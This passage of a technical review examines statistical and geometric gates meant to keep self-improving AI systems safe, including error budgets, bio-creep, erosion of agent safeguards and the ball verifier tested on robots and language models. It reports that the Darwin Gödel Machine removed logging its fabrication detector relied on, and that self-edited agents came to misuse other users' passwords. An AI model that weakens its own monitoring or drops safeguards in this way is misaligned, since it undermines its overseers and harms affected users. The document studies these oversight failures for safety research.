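If every observation is either a win or a loss and each test uses at most N of them, K is at most 2^N. With ten observations per test and B = 0.05, the expected number of acceptances is at most about 51, however long the system runs. With 512 observations the limit is about 10¹⁵³, which is too large to help predict when a real system would stop. If N may grow from one attempt to the next, no single K covers all the tests and the limit disappears. Fixing N is also not enough to impose a limit if the observations follow bell curves, because a single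 observation can then have an arbitrarily large likelihood ratio.

A fixed sample can make a gate nearly useless long before any such limit applies. Wu and colleagues calculated the power of their test, the probability that it accepts a candidate with a given true gain. In their example, the true gain is 0.10, each observation is a win or a loss, and each test can use at most 512 observations.

| Error share | Power of the betting test (λ = 0.2) | Highest power of any test |
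|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test, no shared budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Shared budget, attempt 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Shared budget, attempt 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Shared budget, attempt 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Shared budget, attempt 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The betting test is far from the best possible test, partly because λ = 0.2 is too large for this gain. A mixture of six smaller and larger bets did worse than the single bet, with a power of 1.7% at the tenth attempt. By the fortieth attempt, even the best test would reject 96% of these improvements, so a tester who wants to keep accepting them has to collect more observations.

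### How the certificates performed

The first experiment in *Statistical Gödel Machines* uses a program that calculates integrals. The program's setting is the number of intervals it divides a curve into, and its score is the share of 36 integrals it calculates accurately enough. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. They knew every setting's true score, so they could identify each bad acceptance. All three rules in the table screened each proposed change on eight randomly drawn integrals, and two of them then ran a longer test on the changes that passed.

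| Rule | Runs with a non-improving acceptance | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening and a separate 5% test each time | none | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening and tests with a shared budget | none | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The shared budget needed 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone. It made no errors in 2,000 runs, which supports an upper limit of about 0.2% on the share of runs with an error. But the separate 5% tests made no errors either, and they reached a slightly higher score with fewer comparisons. Any change that affects the score here alters it by at least 1/36 (2.8 percentage points), so a long test can usually recognise a harmful change without a stricter threshold. When the integrals had to be ten times more accurate, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score with less than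 a third of the comparisons. The experiment shows that a longer test can be valuable, but it provides no evidence that sharing the budget adds any benefit.

A second set of simulations included many changes with no effect. The shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with an error from between 3.4% and 4.0% to between 0.15% and 0.2%. Almost all of this reduction came from rejecting changes with no effect, because with separate tests the system already accepted harmful changes extremely rarely. The shared budget also made the system accept fewer improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 with separate tests. Losing those improvements to avoid useless changes is a poor trade if useless changes do no damage.

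The remaining experiment used a real image classifier and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After initial training, the researchers trained three copies of the model further at different learning rates, which control the size of each parameter change. They submitted the best copy to the gate, then repeated the process from whichever model was in use. Each test compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images and counted only the draws that exactly one of the two models classified correctly.

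The first candidate was right on 3,941 of these draws and the incumbent on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the images the researchers used to choose it. In the test, it was right on 401 draws and the new incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the first update had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the second would have added only 0.04 points. If that was the second candidate's true gain, a reliable test would have needed roughly three million draws.

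Each test took about half a minute, compared with four hours for all the training, so gathering evidence takes little time for a classifier with plenty of labelled images. However, the experiment had only two attempts, and the gate would have made the same decisions with a separate 5% test each time, so the results cannot show how often errors occur in a run with many attempts.

### Average scores and rare catastrophes

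The certificate covers the average score on the chosen distribution of cases. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it reaches its destination within 30 seconds without a collision, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent succeeds in 80% of layouts and is too slow in the rest, but never collides. The candidate succeeds in 85% but collides in one layout in a thousand. Its true gain is 0.05, so the gate should accept it. A test with 9,500 layouts would probably include about ten collisions, but each would score 0, the same as a slow trip.

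The tester could give collisions more weight, but the score still has to stay between 0 and 1. If a collision counts for 1 and a slow trip for only 0.001, the benefit of faster trips shrinks to about 0.00005. By the same formula, detecting a gain that small takes billions of observations, although a test that takes into account how little the scores vary would need fewer.

A separate test for collisions is clearer. To certify a collision rate below one in a million, the robot must complete ln(1/αₖ) million trips without a collision, which is 3.7 million at the first attempt and 12.2 million at the hundredth. A simulator that takes a millisecond per trip can run these in one to four hours, but a physical robot cannot. Neither result would prove that the candidate never collides, which is the original definition of safety for the robot. If somebody rearranges the room, the certificate no longer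 applies, because the tester drew the layouts from the old distribution.

### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

A gate does not have to accept or reject a candidate as a whole. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a new policy with one that is already known to be safe enough. For each action, they calculate how much more likely the new policy is to take it than the safe one, and limit this ratio to a maximum β. With the limit in place, the probability of an action is proportional to

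min(new probability, β · safe probability)

Suppose the system has two possible actions, one of them risky. The safe policy takes the risky action 1% of the time, and the new policy takes it 50% of the time. If β is 5, the risky action's probability is capped at 5%, while the alternative keeps its 50%. After the two are rescaled to add up to 100%, the system takes the risky action about 9% of the time.

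To choose β, the method reweights data from earlier policies, in the same way as high-confidence policy improvement, and adds an allowance for the unknown next case. It starts with a very small β and raises it until the estimated harm exceeds the user's limit. A simple search for the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose harm the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues take this selection into account. If harm ranges from 0 to 1 and the user's limit is a, they prove that the expected harm is at most

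a + max(a, 1 − a) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change if the data contained one different case.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a protein design problem. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. The method kept this share close to the user's limit. Limits above 60% also led to slightly better designs, because the system wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences.

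This guarantee is much weaker than an error budget for the whole run. It limits the average harm at each step, so the total expected harm can keep growing for as long as the system operates. A per-step limit is reasonable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but not when a single failure is unacceptable. The method also requires the exact probability of each action, and the guarantee can fail if the kinds of cases change.

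### Certificates for AI agents

Several researchers have recently applied certificates to AI agents that revise the software around a fixed language model. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes one such system, SEA, which builds directly on Statistical Gödel Machines. One of SEA's gates tests each revision against the current version on the same tasks and divides a fixed error budget over the attempts using a version of the slow schedule, 1/(k ln²(k + 1)).

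Sengupta addresses a problem that the robot example leaves out. An installed revision can change which situations the agent meets, so the test may no longer represent the agent's work. SEA therefore subtracts a penalty from the lower bound on a revision's gain, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two versions' results. Choosing the penalty correctly requires knowing how strongly a revision affects future situations. If the user sets a tolerance, the gate also accepts a lower bound slightly below zero, and a certificate no longer guarantees an improvement.

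Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combined system safe. The experiments do not test this gate either, because it took too long and was switched off. Without it, SEA raised the number of software problems solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks an agent used to fail from those it used to complete. Its first rule requires a large enough gain on the failed tasks and limits the average change on the others. All the permitted change could be a loss, so if the agent fails 20% of its tasks and the permitted change on the remaining 80% is 0.05, the overall loss could be as large as 0.04. The gain from the failed tasks must exceed this loss by more than the possible measurement error. As in Statistical Gödel Machines,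 a union bound over all the steps gives a guarantee for the whole run, and the certified gains can be added together.

Because this test treats every permitted change as a loss, it limits how good an agent can already be and still pass. If each task either succeeds or fails and the permitted change is 0.05, an agent that already completes about 95% of its tasks cannot pass, even with perfect measurements, because too few failures remain to outweigh the assumed loss. A second rule measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements above this limit. But Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, reliable tests require more evaluation as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains become harder to distinguish from losses.

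They tested their first approach on DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. Three methods generated 288 revisions in total. On tasks set aside for measurement, between 26% and 39% of each method's revisions appeared to meet the target, but only two of the 288 passed the gate.

Some of the others may have looked good by chance, but at least one was probably a real improvement. After more runs, the researchers were 95% confident that it raised the average success rate on the measurement tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. In the gate's test, its gains on previously failed tasks had contributed an estimated 14.6 points to the average score, but with only 48 test tasks, the lower bound on this contribution was 3.8 points, below the 5 that the rule required.

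## How safety can decline although every update passes

An error budget limits how often a gate accepts an update that fails the gate's standard. If the standard allows a small loss of safety at each step, those losses can add up to a large decline even if the gate never makes an error.

### Small permitted losses add up

Suppose the robot's first controller gets through 99% of layouts without a collision, and the gate measures these rates perfectly and accepts any candidate at most 0.5 percentage points worse than the incumbent. The first accepted candidate may get through 98.5% of layouts, the second 98% and the twentieth 89%. The robot now collides in 11% of layouts instead of 1%, although the gate applied its rule correctly all 20 times. If the gate had compared each candidate with the first controller, nothing below 98.5% would have passed.

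Gates have tolerances because no finite test can show that two controllers are exactly equally safe. Suppose a candidate shortens the trip but collides in 1% of layouts, the same rate as the current controller. A test that requires evidence of fewer collisions, with a 5% error probability, would reject it about 95% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the tester only has to show that the candidate's collision rate is at most 0.5 points higher. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the two controllers' collisions are unrelated, testing on about 6,800 layouts gives this candidate a 90% chance of passing. A tolerance of 0.05 points would require 100 times as many layouts.

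The amount of the tolerance that the system uses up depends on its search. If each accepted update were equally likely to gain or lose half a point, 20 updates would typically move the rate only about two points up or down. But the robot's search favours short trips, which pass close to obstacles, so losses will probably outnumber gains.

The gate that Wu and colleagues propose has no tolerance, because each candidate must show a real gain. But if the score combines speed and safety, safety can still decline at every step.

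### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one that passed. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studied the same effect in diagnostic software that keeps changing. It allowed the manufacturer to propose any modification, including new parameters, so its results apply directly to parameter updates.

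The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies correctly. An update is acceptable if neither rate falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

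The study tested six policies. Blind approves everything, and Fixed never changes the original. Reset compares each candidate with the latest approved version, and Baseline compares it with the original, both with a 5% error probability. BAC and BABR compare each candidate with every version approved so far. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. BABR allows more bad approvals if the software has recently shown clear improvements.

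Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions does not require extra error allowance. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass a comparison with at least one version relative to which it is unacceptable, and if the test is valid, the probability of this is at most α. Further comparisons can only make approval less likely, for good candidates as well as bad ones.

The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep over 200 time points. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one rate and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two rates alternating. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, yet every two updates lowered both rates by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows averages over 50 runs from the preprint by Feng, Emerson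 and Simon (2019). The figure for bad approvals is the highest average number in any window.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Reset (latest version) | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Baseline (original) | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
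| BAC (all approved versions) | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| BABR (all approved versions) | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 71.1% | 15.00 |

Comparing candidates with the latest version failed in the first simulation, where the software lost about seven points on both rates. Comparing them with the original prevents a fall below the starting level but does not protect later gains. In the second simulation, once the software had improved by ten points, Baseline would still approve a version that lost most of that improvement. Comparing candidates with every approved version does both, because a candidate has to stay within the tolerance of the best version on each rate.

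BAC's guarantee makes approvals slower. Each test uses part of the allowance of 0.2, and that part becomes available again only when the test leaves the window. If the allowance is spread evenly, each test has an error probability of about 1.3%, compared with 5% for Reset. With an infinite window, no part of the allowance would ever become available again, so later improvements would be less and less likely to be approved, as with any error budget for a whole run. A finite window avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee, so BAC may make about two bad approvals over 150 time points.

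In a simulation where every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both rates, average sensitivity over 20 time points was 79.0% under Blind, 77.1% under Reset and 75.3% under BAC. BABR did only slightly better than BAC, at 75.7%. When improvements came slowly, BABR often found no clear improvement within a window, so it gained little extra allowance. The published text gives a 4% difference between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but in the preprint's table the final versions are equally good.

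The guarantees also require that versions that perform well continue to do so. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose ranking changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. They conclude that a fully automatic policy cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve updates quickly, and suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years.

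### Safeguards that the score barely measures

Safety can also decline under a gate with no tolerance for harm if the system has more than one safeguard. Suppose one layout in a thousand is dangerous, and the robot has two independent safeguards that each fail in 1% of dangerous layouts. The robot collides only if both fail, which happens in one layout in ten million. An update that disables one safeguard raises the rate to one in 100,000. A test with 9,500 layouts has only a 9% chance of including a collision, so the gate will probably accept the update if the update shortens the trip. If a later update disables the other safeguard, the robot collides in one layout in a thousand.

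*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this effect in AI agents that edit the prompts and rules around a fixed language model. In one environment, the agent's notes contained passwords for several apps. As a trap, some tasks included a working password that belonged to another user. Four written safeguards protected against misuse: a label with each note's owner, a check of the password before use, a check of the account after login, and a general rule against acting for other people.

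They measured the agent's behaviour with all 16 combinations of safeguards and called a combination protected if the agent caused harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model, either the owner labels or the password check was enough to protect the agent. The full set had a margin of two, meaning it took at least two deletions to make it unprotected. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, which a gate that tested four trap tasks would detect about 6% of the time.

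In most of their 411 runs, each step was a proposal to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. A gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks, about 10% of them traps. The next table covers six runs for each of five gates. Its last column shows how often the final agents misused passwords when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| The gate accepts the edited agent if it | Runs that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
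|---|---|---|---|
| solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| solves more tasks and causes no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| solves more tasks and passes a harm audit of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| solves more tasks and stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The harm audit kept every agent safe with the original model but did not prevent the loss of spare safeguards. The weaker model relied mainly on the owner labels, so it needed safeguards that DeepSeek could do without. This result depends on the replacement model, as the corresponding differences between gates were small with two stronger models.

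The significance test did best here because the safeguards barely affected task success, so most apparent gains from deleting them were due to chance. In the second environment, an agent cleaned up files for a simulated operations service and had only three steps per task. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all its safeguards and 100% without them. Deleting a safeguard now really did improve task success, which the gate measured, and 7 of 12 runs ended up unprotected even with the significance test.

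Testing on more tasks made the decline in safety worse. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six runs stayed protected under a significance test on 20 tasks, but all six ended up unprotected when the same test used 40. A larger test is better at detecting real gains, including gains from removing a safeguard. Increasing the sample solved the problem of disappearing acceptances under a shared error budget, but it does not help when the score omits what the safeguards protect.

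Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their figures do not measure how often ordinary self-improvement removes safeguards. They also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, three times. GEPA kept every password rule, but two of the three final agents misused passwords with the weaker model, one in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40. One reason may be a new instruction to log in with the stored passwords, which DeepSeek's other rules had overridden.

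These experiments changed text and left the model's parameters fixed. Their reasoning also applies to parameter updates, because a test of behaviour cannot detect the loss of a safeguard that the tested cases do not need, but their percentages do not. A neural network also has no list of safeguards that a tester could delete one by one. For the robot, measuring how closely it passes each obstacle is better than counting collisions. Five updates that each bring it 2 cm closer to a table leg can reduce a clearance of 10 cm to zero, although the collision count stays at zero until the last update. The same shrinking margin is a problem for proofs that build on one another.

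### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Updates that were approved separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the robot normally stops 10 cm from an obstacle. One update makes it drive faster and another makes it brake later, and each moves the stopping point 6 cm closer to the obstacle. Either update alone leaves 4 cm, but with both installed the robot hits the obstacle.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such pairs among changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their introductory example, one change adds Bob to a group with access to stored bank accounts, and another stores a new account. Neither change alone gives Bob access to the new account, but the two together do. Using Qwen3-32B with fixed parameters, they tested the original agent, each change alone, and both changes together.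 They counted a pair only if the original agent and both single changes were safe and each change preserved the agent's usefulness.

| Test collection | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

For the triples, each change was safe alone and in every pair, so even checking every pair would have missed these failures. The rates differ widely between collections because the tasks and the ways of choosing combinations differ, so none of these rates is an estimate for agents in general.

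Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have n saved states, there are 3n² + n³ combinations across two or three of them. That is 1,300 combinations for n = 10 and about a million for n = 100. At n = 100, adding one state to any of the three creates another 10,200. With 20 separately approved parameter updates, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

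A gate for parameter updates can avoid most of this work by testing the complete candidate, which already contains every accepted update, so it has to test only the combination it is about to install. The danger arises when different teams approve updates against the same old version and then merge them, or when people combine LoRA adapters that nobody has tested together.

Testing the whole system still misses combinations that matter only in situations outside the test. SHE, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared, re-evaluates the whole agent after each change, and it reduced failures on AgentDojo from 22 to 6. Their own method records which components might interact and checks an action when all the components in a recorded combination are active. This left two failures on AgentDojo and one in the other two collections combined. It checked 20–34% of actions and added 20–33 seconds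 per task, compared with 81–140 seconds for checking every action. Such a monitor has to detect which changes are active, but once parameter updates are merged into one set of numbers, every update is always active.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In the HyperSafe tests described earlier, language models gave harmful responses much more often after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning tasks were harmless. A gate that measured only performance on those tasks could accept such an update.

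Safety can decline even if a gate limits how much harm each update may add. Fine-tuning consists of many small parameter changes, and a tester can save a new version after any number of them. If a 20-point rise in harmful responses were spread evenly over 40 saved versions, each would be half a point worse than the last. A gate that compared each version with the previous one and allowed a rise of 0.5 points would accept all 40.

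The HyperSafe figures compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the damage keeps growing when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. So and colleagues cite several studies from 2026 in which self-evolving agents became less safe. They also mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It removed the logging that its detector for made-up results relied on, but this was a change to code, so it is weak evidence of how fast self-training would weaken safety in a model's parameters.

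### What prevents the decline, and what it costs

A designer could set a total tolerance for the run and divide it among the updates, as with an error budget. Dividing a tolerance increases the number of observations far more than dividing an error probability does, because halving a tolerance quadruples the number required. If a total tolerance of 1 point is divided equally among 20 updates, each gets 0.05 points, and by the earlier calculation each test requires about 680,000 layouts. With the decreasing shares 1/[k(k + 1)], the first update gets 0.5 points and requires 6,800 layouts, while the twentieth gets 0.0024 points and requires about 300 million.

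Comparing every candidate directly with the original takes much less testing. To show that a candidate is at most 1 point worse, the tester needs about 1,700 layouts if the two are equally safe, regardless of how many updates came before. To protect later gains as well, the tester can add the best version so far as a second reference. The tester has to keep both old controllers working and run them on the same new layouts as the candidate, because the room may have changed since the tester recorded their old scores.

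It is safer to keep the reference version fixed and draw new layouts for each test, because updates can overfit to a fixed set. Reusing the layouts would save effort, though, and an FDA page describes research into approving software changes by reusing one central benchmark dataset. A fixed limit, such as a collision rate of 1%, also prevents unlimited decline and doesn't require an old controller, but it allows a controller that collides in one layout in a million to deteriorate until it collides in 1% of them.

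These comparisons can't detect a danger that the measure leaves out. The tester needs tests for spare safeguards as well as the separate test for collisions. In the environment with three steps per task, the gate that required agents to stay protected if any one safeguard was removed kept every run protected, but reduced task success by 35 percentage points. Making only the most important safeguard uneditable also kept all six runs protected and reduced task success by 5 points, but the designer has to know in advance which safeguard is most important.

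Freezing some of a neural network's parameters does not guarantee that the behaviour they produce stays the same, because updates elsewhere can change their inputs. The robot's designer could instead put an emergency stop outside the network and connect it directly to a distance sensor. The network might then come to depend on the stop without anyone noticing. The tester can check for this in simulation by also running each candidate with the stop switched off and rejecting any that collides more often than the original controller did.

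## Proving a neighbourhood of parameters safe in advance

If a robot never comes within 10 cm of an obstacle, and an update can shift its path by at most 4 cm, we know without testing it that the updated robot cannot hit anything. Scrivens uses this argument to build a gate called the ball verifier, which accepts every update that stays close enough to a controller the oracle has already found safe.

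### From clearance to a safe distance

Let θ₀ be the parameters of a controller that has completed a fixed list of trips without a collision. For the simulated robot with 240 parameters, the list contains 100 pairs of starting points and destinations. The safety margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle at any moment of these trips. The Lipschitz constant L limits how strongly the path can react to the parameters. For every other controller θ, every trip on the list and every moment t,

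|path of θ at t − path of θ₀ at t| ≤ L · ‖θ − θ₀‖

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the straight-line distance between the two parameter vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Now suppose θ is closer to θ₀ than r = m/L. At every moment, the new path is then within L·‖θ − θ₀‖ of the old one, which is less than L·r = m. The old path stayed at least m away from every obstacle, so the new one stays at least m − L·‖θ − θ₀‖ away, which is above zero. Every controller inside the ball of radius r around θ₀ is therefore safe on the listed trips. The gate only has to calculate ‖θ − θ₀‖, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds for this robot, compared with 410 for the oracle.

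Scrivens's Theorem 2 states that this gate meets both dual conditions. Its δ is zero at every step. If the training program keeps adding random noise of the same size to θ₀, each proposal has the same positive chance of landing in the ball, so the safe-acceptance rates have an infinite sum. However, every accepted controller is within r of the original, so the system may hardly change even though the sum is infinite.

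The guarantee also covers only the 100 listed trips. To cover every trip in the robot's 20-by-20 area, a tester could reserve half the margin for parameter changes and half for the gaps between tested trips. Even if the path never shifted by more than the start and destination did, this would require testing a grid of about 230 million trips.

### The robot with 240 parameters

Scrivens searched 5,000 randomly generated controllers for the one with the largest margin, which was m = 0.326. With L = 44.57, the radius is

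r = 0.326 / 44.57 = 0.0073

Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters has a typical length of σ√d. With σ = 0.00033 and d = 240, the length is about 0.005, inside the ball. With σ = 0.01, the noise level that produced the 81% base rate, the length is about 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius. These lengths vary little in 240 dimensions, so practically every update with the smaller σ passes. The chance that an update with the larger σ lands in the ball is about 10⁻²⁶⁸.

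The gate accepted all 500 of the smaller updates, and none was unsafe. Each must have started from the same controller, because if they had built on one another, three in random directions would typically add up to a length of 0.009, which is outside the ball. In a separate experiment, Scrivens let the program move steadily in whichever direction improved the score. After 200 accepted steps, it had used up 95% of the radius, and the score had risen by about 3%.

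### Estimated and proved constants

The proof depends on the value of L, and 44.57 is an estimate. Scrivens perturbed the controller 300 times, took the largest observed ratio of path change to parameter change, and multiplied it by 2.5 as a safety margin.

In 240 dimensions, random perturbations can easily miss the dangerous direction. Suppose the path reacts to parameter changes in one direction only. A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to that direction, so testing it typically gives about 6% of the true constant. The largest result from 250 random tests would be about 19%. Multiplying by 2.5 raises this to 48%, so the calculated radius would be about twice the safe one. Scrivens also changed 50 parameters one at a time, but this helps only if the sensitive direction is close to the axis of one of those parameters.

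A random soundness check has the same weakness. Scrivens tested 200 random controllers from inside the ball, and all were safe. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of 1.5% on the unsafe share of random controllers in the ball. In the example with one sensitive direction, fewer than one in a trillion would be unsafe, so the check would pass. But a search that moved in the sensitive direction would reach an unsafe controller about halfway to the edge. A search for shorter trips could well move that way, since cutting corners changes the path. Scrivens lists not analysing adversarial updates as a limitation.

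Mathematical bounds on L avoid the sampling problem but are much larger. For the 240-parameter controller, a general bound that grows exponentially with trip length and the strength of the network's internal feedback gives L = 3,227. A tighter bound, which tracks each tested trip's sensitivity over time, gives 112 in one calculation and 141 in another. Scrivens compared the tighter bound with estimated constants for seven controllers of different sizes, four of which appear here.

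| Parameters | Radius from estimated L | Radius from calculated bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 | 7 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 | 13 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 | 203 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 769 |

Scrivens calls the zero error rate unconditional up to 17,408 parameters because of these calculated bounds. But the 500 accepted updates were about 0.005 long, more than twice the calculated radius of 0.0021, so a gate that used that radius would have rejected almost all of them. For the largest controller, an update within the calculated radius changes each parameter by about 0.0000002, too little for common 16-bit number formats to record in most parameters.

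Scrivens also reports that the usable noise per parameter shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. This result comes from the estimated radii, which vary without a clear trend. From the smallest controller to the largest, the usable noise falls by a factor of 38 with the estimated radii and about 4,000 with the calculated ones.

The tighter bound also needs another step before it is a proof. The calculation uses the sensitivities along the original controller's trips, but L has to hold for every controller in the ball, and the others can have higher sensitivities.

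### Moving the ball

When the search nears the edge of the ball, the tester can start again from a new centre, a method Scrivens calls ball chaining. At each stage, the tester measures the current controller's margin, estimates L again and sets the radius to m/(2.5·L). The training program then proposes changes, and the gate accepts those inside the ball. At the end of the stage, the oracle checks the accepted controller with the best score. If that controller is safe with some margin left, it becomes the next centre.

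The next table covers ten stages for each of three systems. The margins and radii come from single runs, while the gains are averages over five random seeds. Reacher is the simulated arm with 496 parameters.

| System | Margin, first to last stage | Radius, first to last stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 240 parameters | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 | score up 10.4% |
| Reacher | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | reward up 4.31 |
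| Reacher with two obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | reward up 3.21 |

On the plain version of Reacher, the arm's parameters moved an average of 17 times the first radius from their original values, with no false acceptances. Safety for this arm means only an average reward above −20, so a higher reward increases the margin by definition. Scrivens nevertheless finds it remarkable that the margin grew, and concludes that improvement made the system safer.

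Adding obstacles separates reward from safety, and the margin then shrinks almost to zero. The reward rose from −11.8 to −9.8 over the first six stages and then stopped improving, because the remaining balls were too small to allow much movement. Scrivens acknowledges that this is expected when the search pushes towards an obstacle. In this run, each stage used up about 35% of the remaining margin. If that continued with a constant L, all future radii would add up to less than three times the first one, however many stages followed. Chaining can therefore keep accepting updates indefinitely while the parameters stay within that limited distance.

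One of the five seeds with obstacles also produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. A correct margin and a valid L would have prevented all of them, so at least one estimate in that run must have been wrong, despite the safety factor of 2.5.

Chaining also takes more computation than a distance check. For the 240-parameter robot, estimating L for the first ball required simulating 300 perturbed controllers. If each new ball requires as many, the tester simulates 300 controllers to avoid running the oracle on the 50 proposals in that stage. Running the oracle on all 50 would take less computation and allow much larger updates. If the oracle itself tests only a random sample of layouts, each new centre also needs its own share of the error budget.

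### GPT-2 and Qwen

In the GPT-2 experiment, a model counts as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stays below twice its value after fine-tuning. The margin was 16.3 and the estimated L was 0.168, including a safety factor of five. Dividing the margin by L gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the add-on's parameter vector.

All 50 random updates inside the capped ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. The reported safe-acceptance rate of 0.352 is 50 out of these 142 safe updates, so it depends on how many updates Scrivens tested outside the ball. The eight unsafe updates also cast doubt on the estimate of L. If any of them was shorter than 97, which is 19 times the length of the parameter vector, the true L must be larger than 0.168.

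For larger language models, Scrivens derives a formula for L in Proposition 3. It covers transformers when training changes only LoRA adapters in their attention layers. The check in the proposition multiplies the size of each layer's change by that layer's constant and adds up the results. However, a change in one layer also passes through every later layer, and each can amplify it. The derivation in the appendix includes a factor for this amplification, but the check omits it. The radii Scrivens lists for four models match 0.3 divided by the product of the number of layers and the layer constant, with no amplification factor. If each of the 27 layers after the first in a 28-layer model could double a change, the missing factor for the first layer would be about 134 million.

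Even without that factor, the formula gives a radius of only 0.00011 for a model the size of Qwen-7B, enough for about two training steps. The experiment on the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used estimated constants and a radius of 0.011, a hundred times larger. Scrivens trained an adapter with about 1.26 million parameters for 200 steps. Whenever a step left the ball, an oracle tested the model on a set of adversarial prompts.

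| | 10-prompt oracle | 50-prompt oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without an oracle call | 158 (79%) | 151 (75.5%) |
| Oracle calls | 42 | 49 |
| Failed oracle checks | 0 | 20 |
| Final model safe | yes | no (98% of prompts passed) |

Scrivens argues that the larger oracle leaves the guarantee unaffected, because the mechanism works with any oracle and the gate accepted nearly the same share of steps both times. The mathematical statement does hold for any oracle if m and L are correct for that oracle. But a run cannot end with an unsafe model if it starts from a safe one, accepts only steps inside valid balls and discards every model that fails a check. Since this run did end with an unsafe model, either it kept or built on an unsafe model, or a ball around a safe model contained an unsafe one. The guarantee did not protect the final model in either case.

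The choice of margin may explain the failure. Scrivens set m to 1.0, the share of prompts the model passed at the start. But one failure in 50 was enough to make the final model unsafe, so the margin was at most 0.02 and the radius should have been at least 50 times smaller. Even the smaller radius would not prove safety, because the pass rate jumps when a tiny parameter change turns a refusal into a harmful answer, and no finite L can bound a jump. A valid margin would need a quantity that changes smoothly, such as how much more probable a refusal is than a harmful answer.

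The similar acceptance rates in the two runs are also weak evidence. The ball check depends on distance, and both runs used the same radius of 0.011, so it would accept a similar share of steps however many prompts the model failed. The oracle did not test the 158 or 151 steps that the ball accepted, so it is unknown how many of those were unsafe. The ball did provide a schedule for testing, with more frequent checks early on, when the training steps were larger. Testing every fifth step would have taken 40 oracle calls, about as many as the ball's schedule took.

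### Is the ball verifier a classifier?

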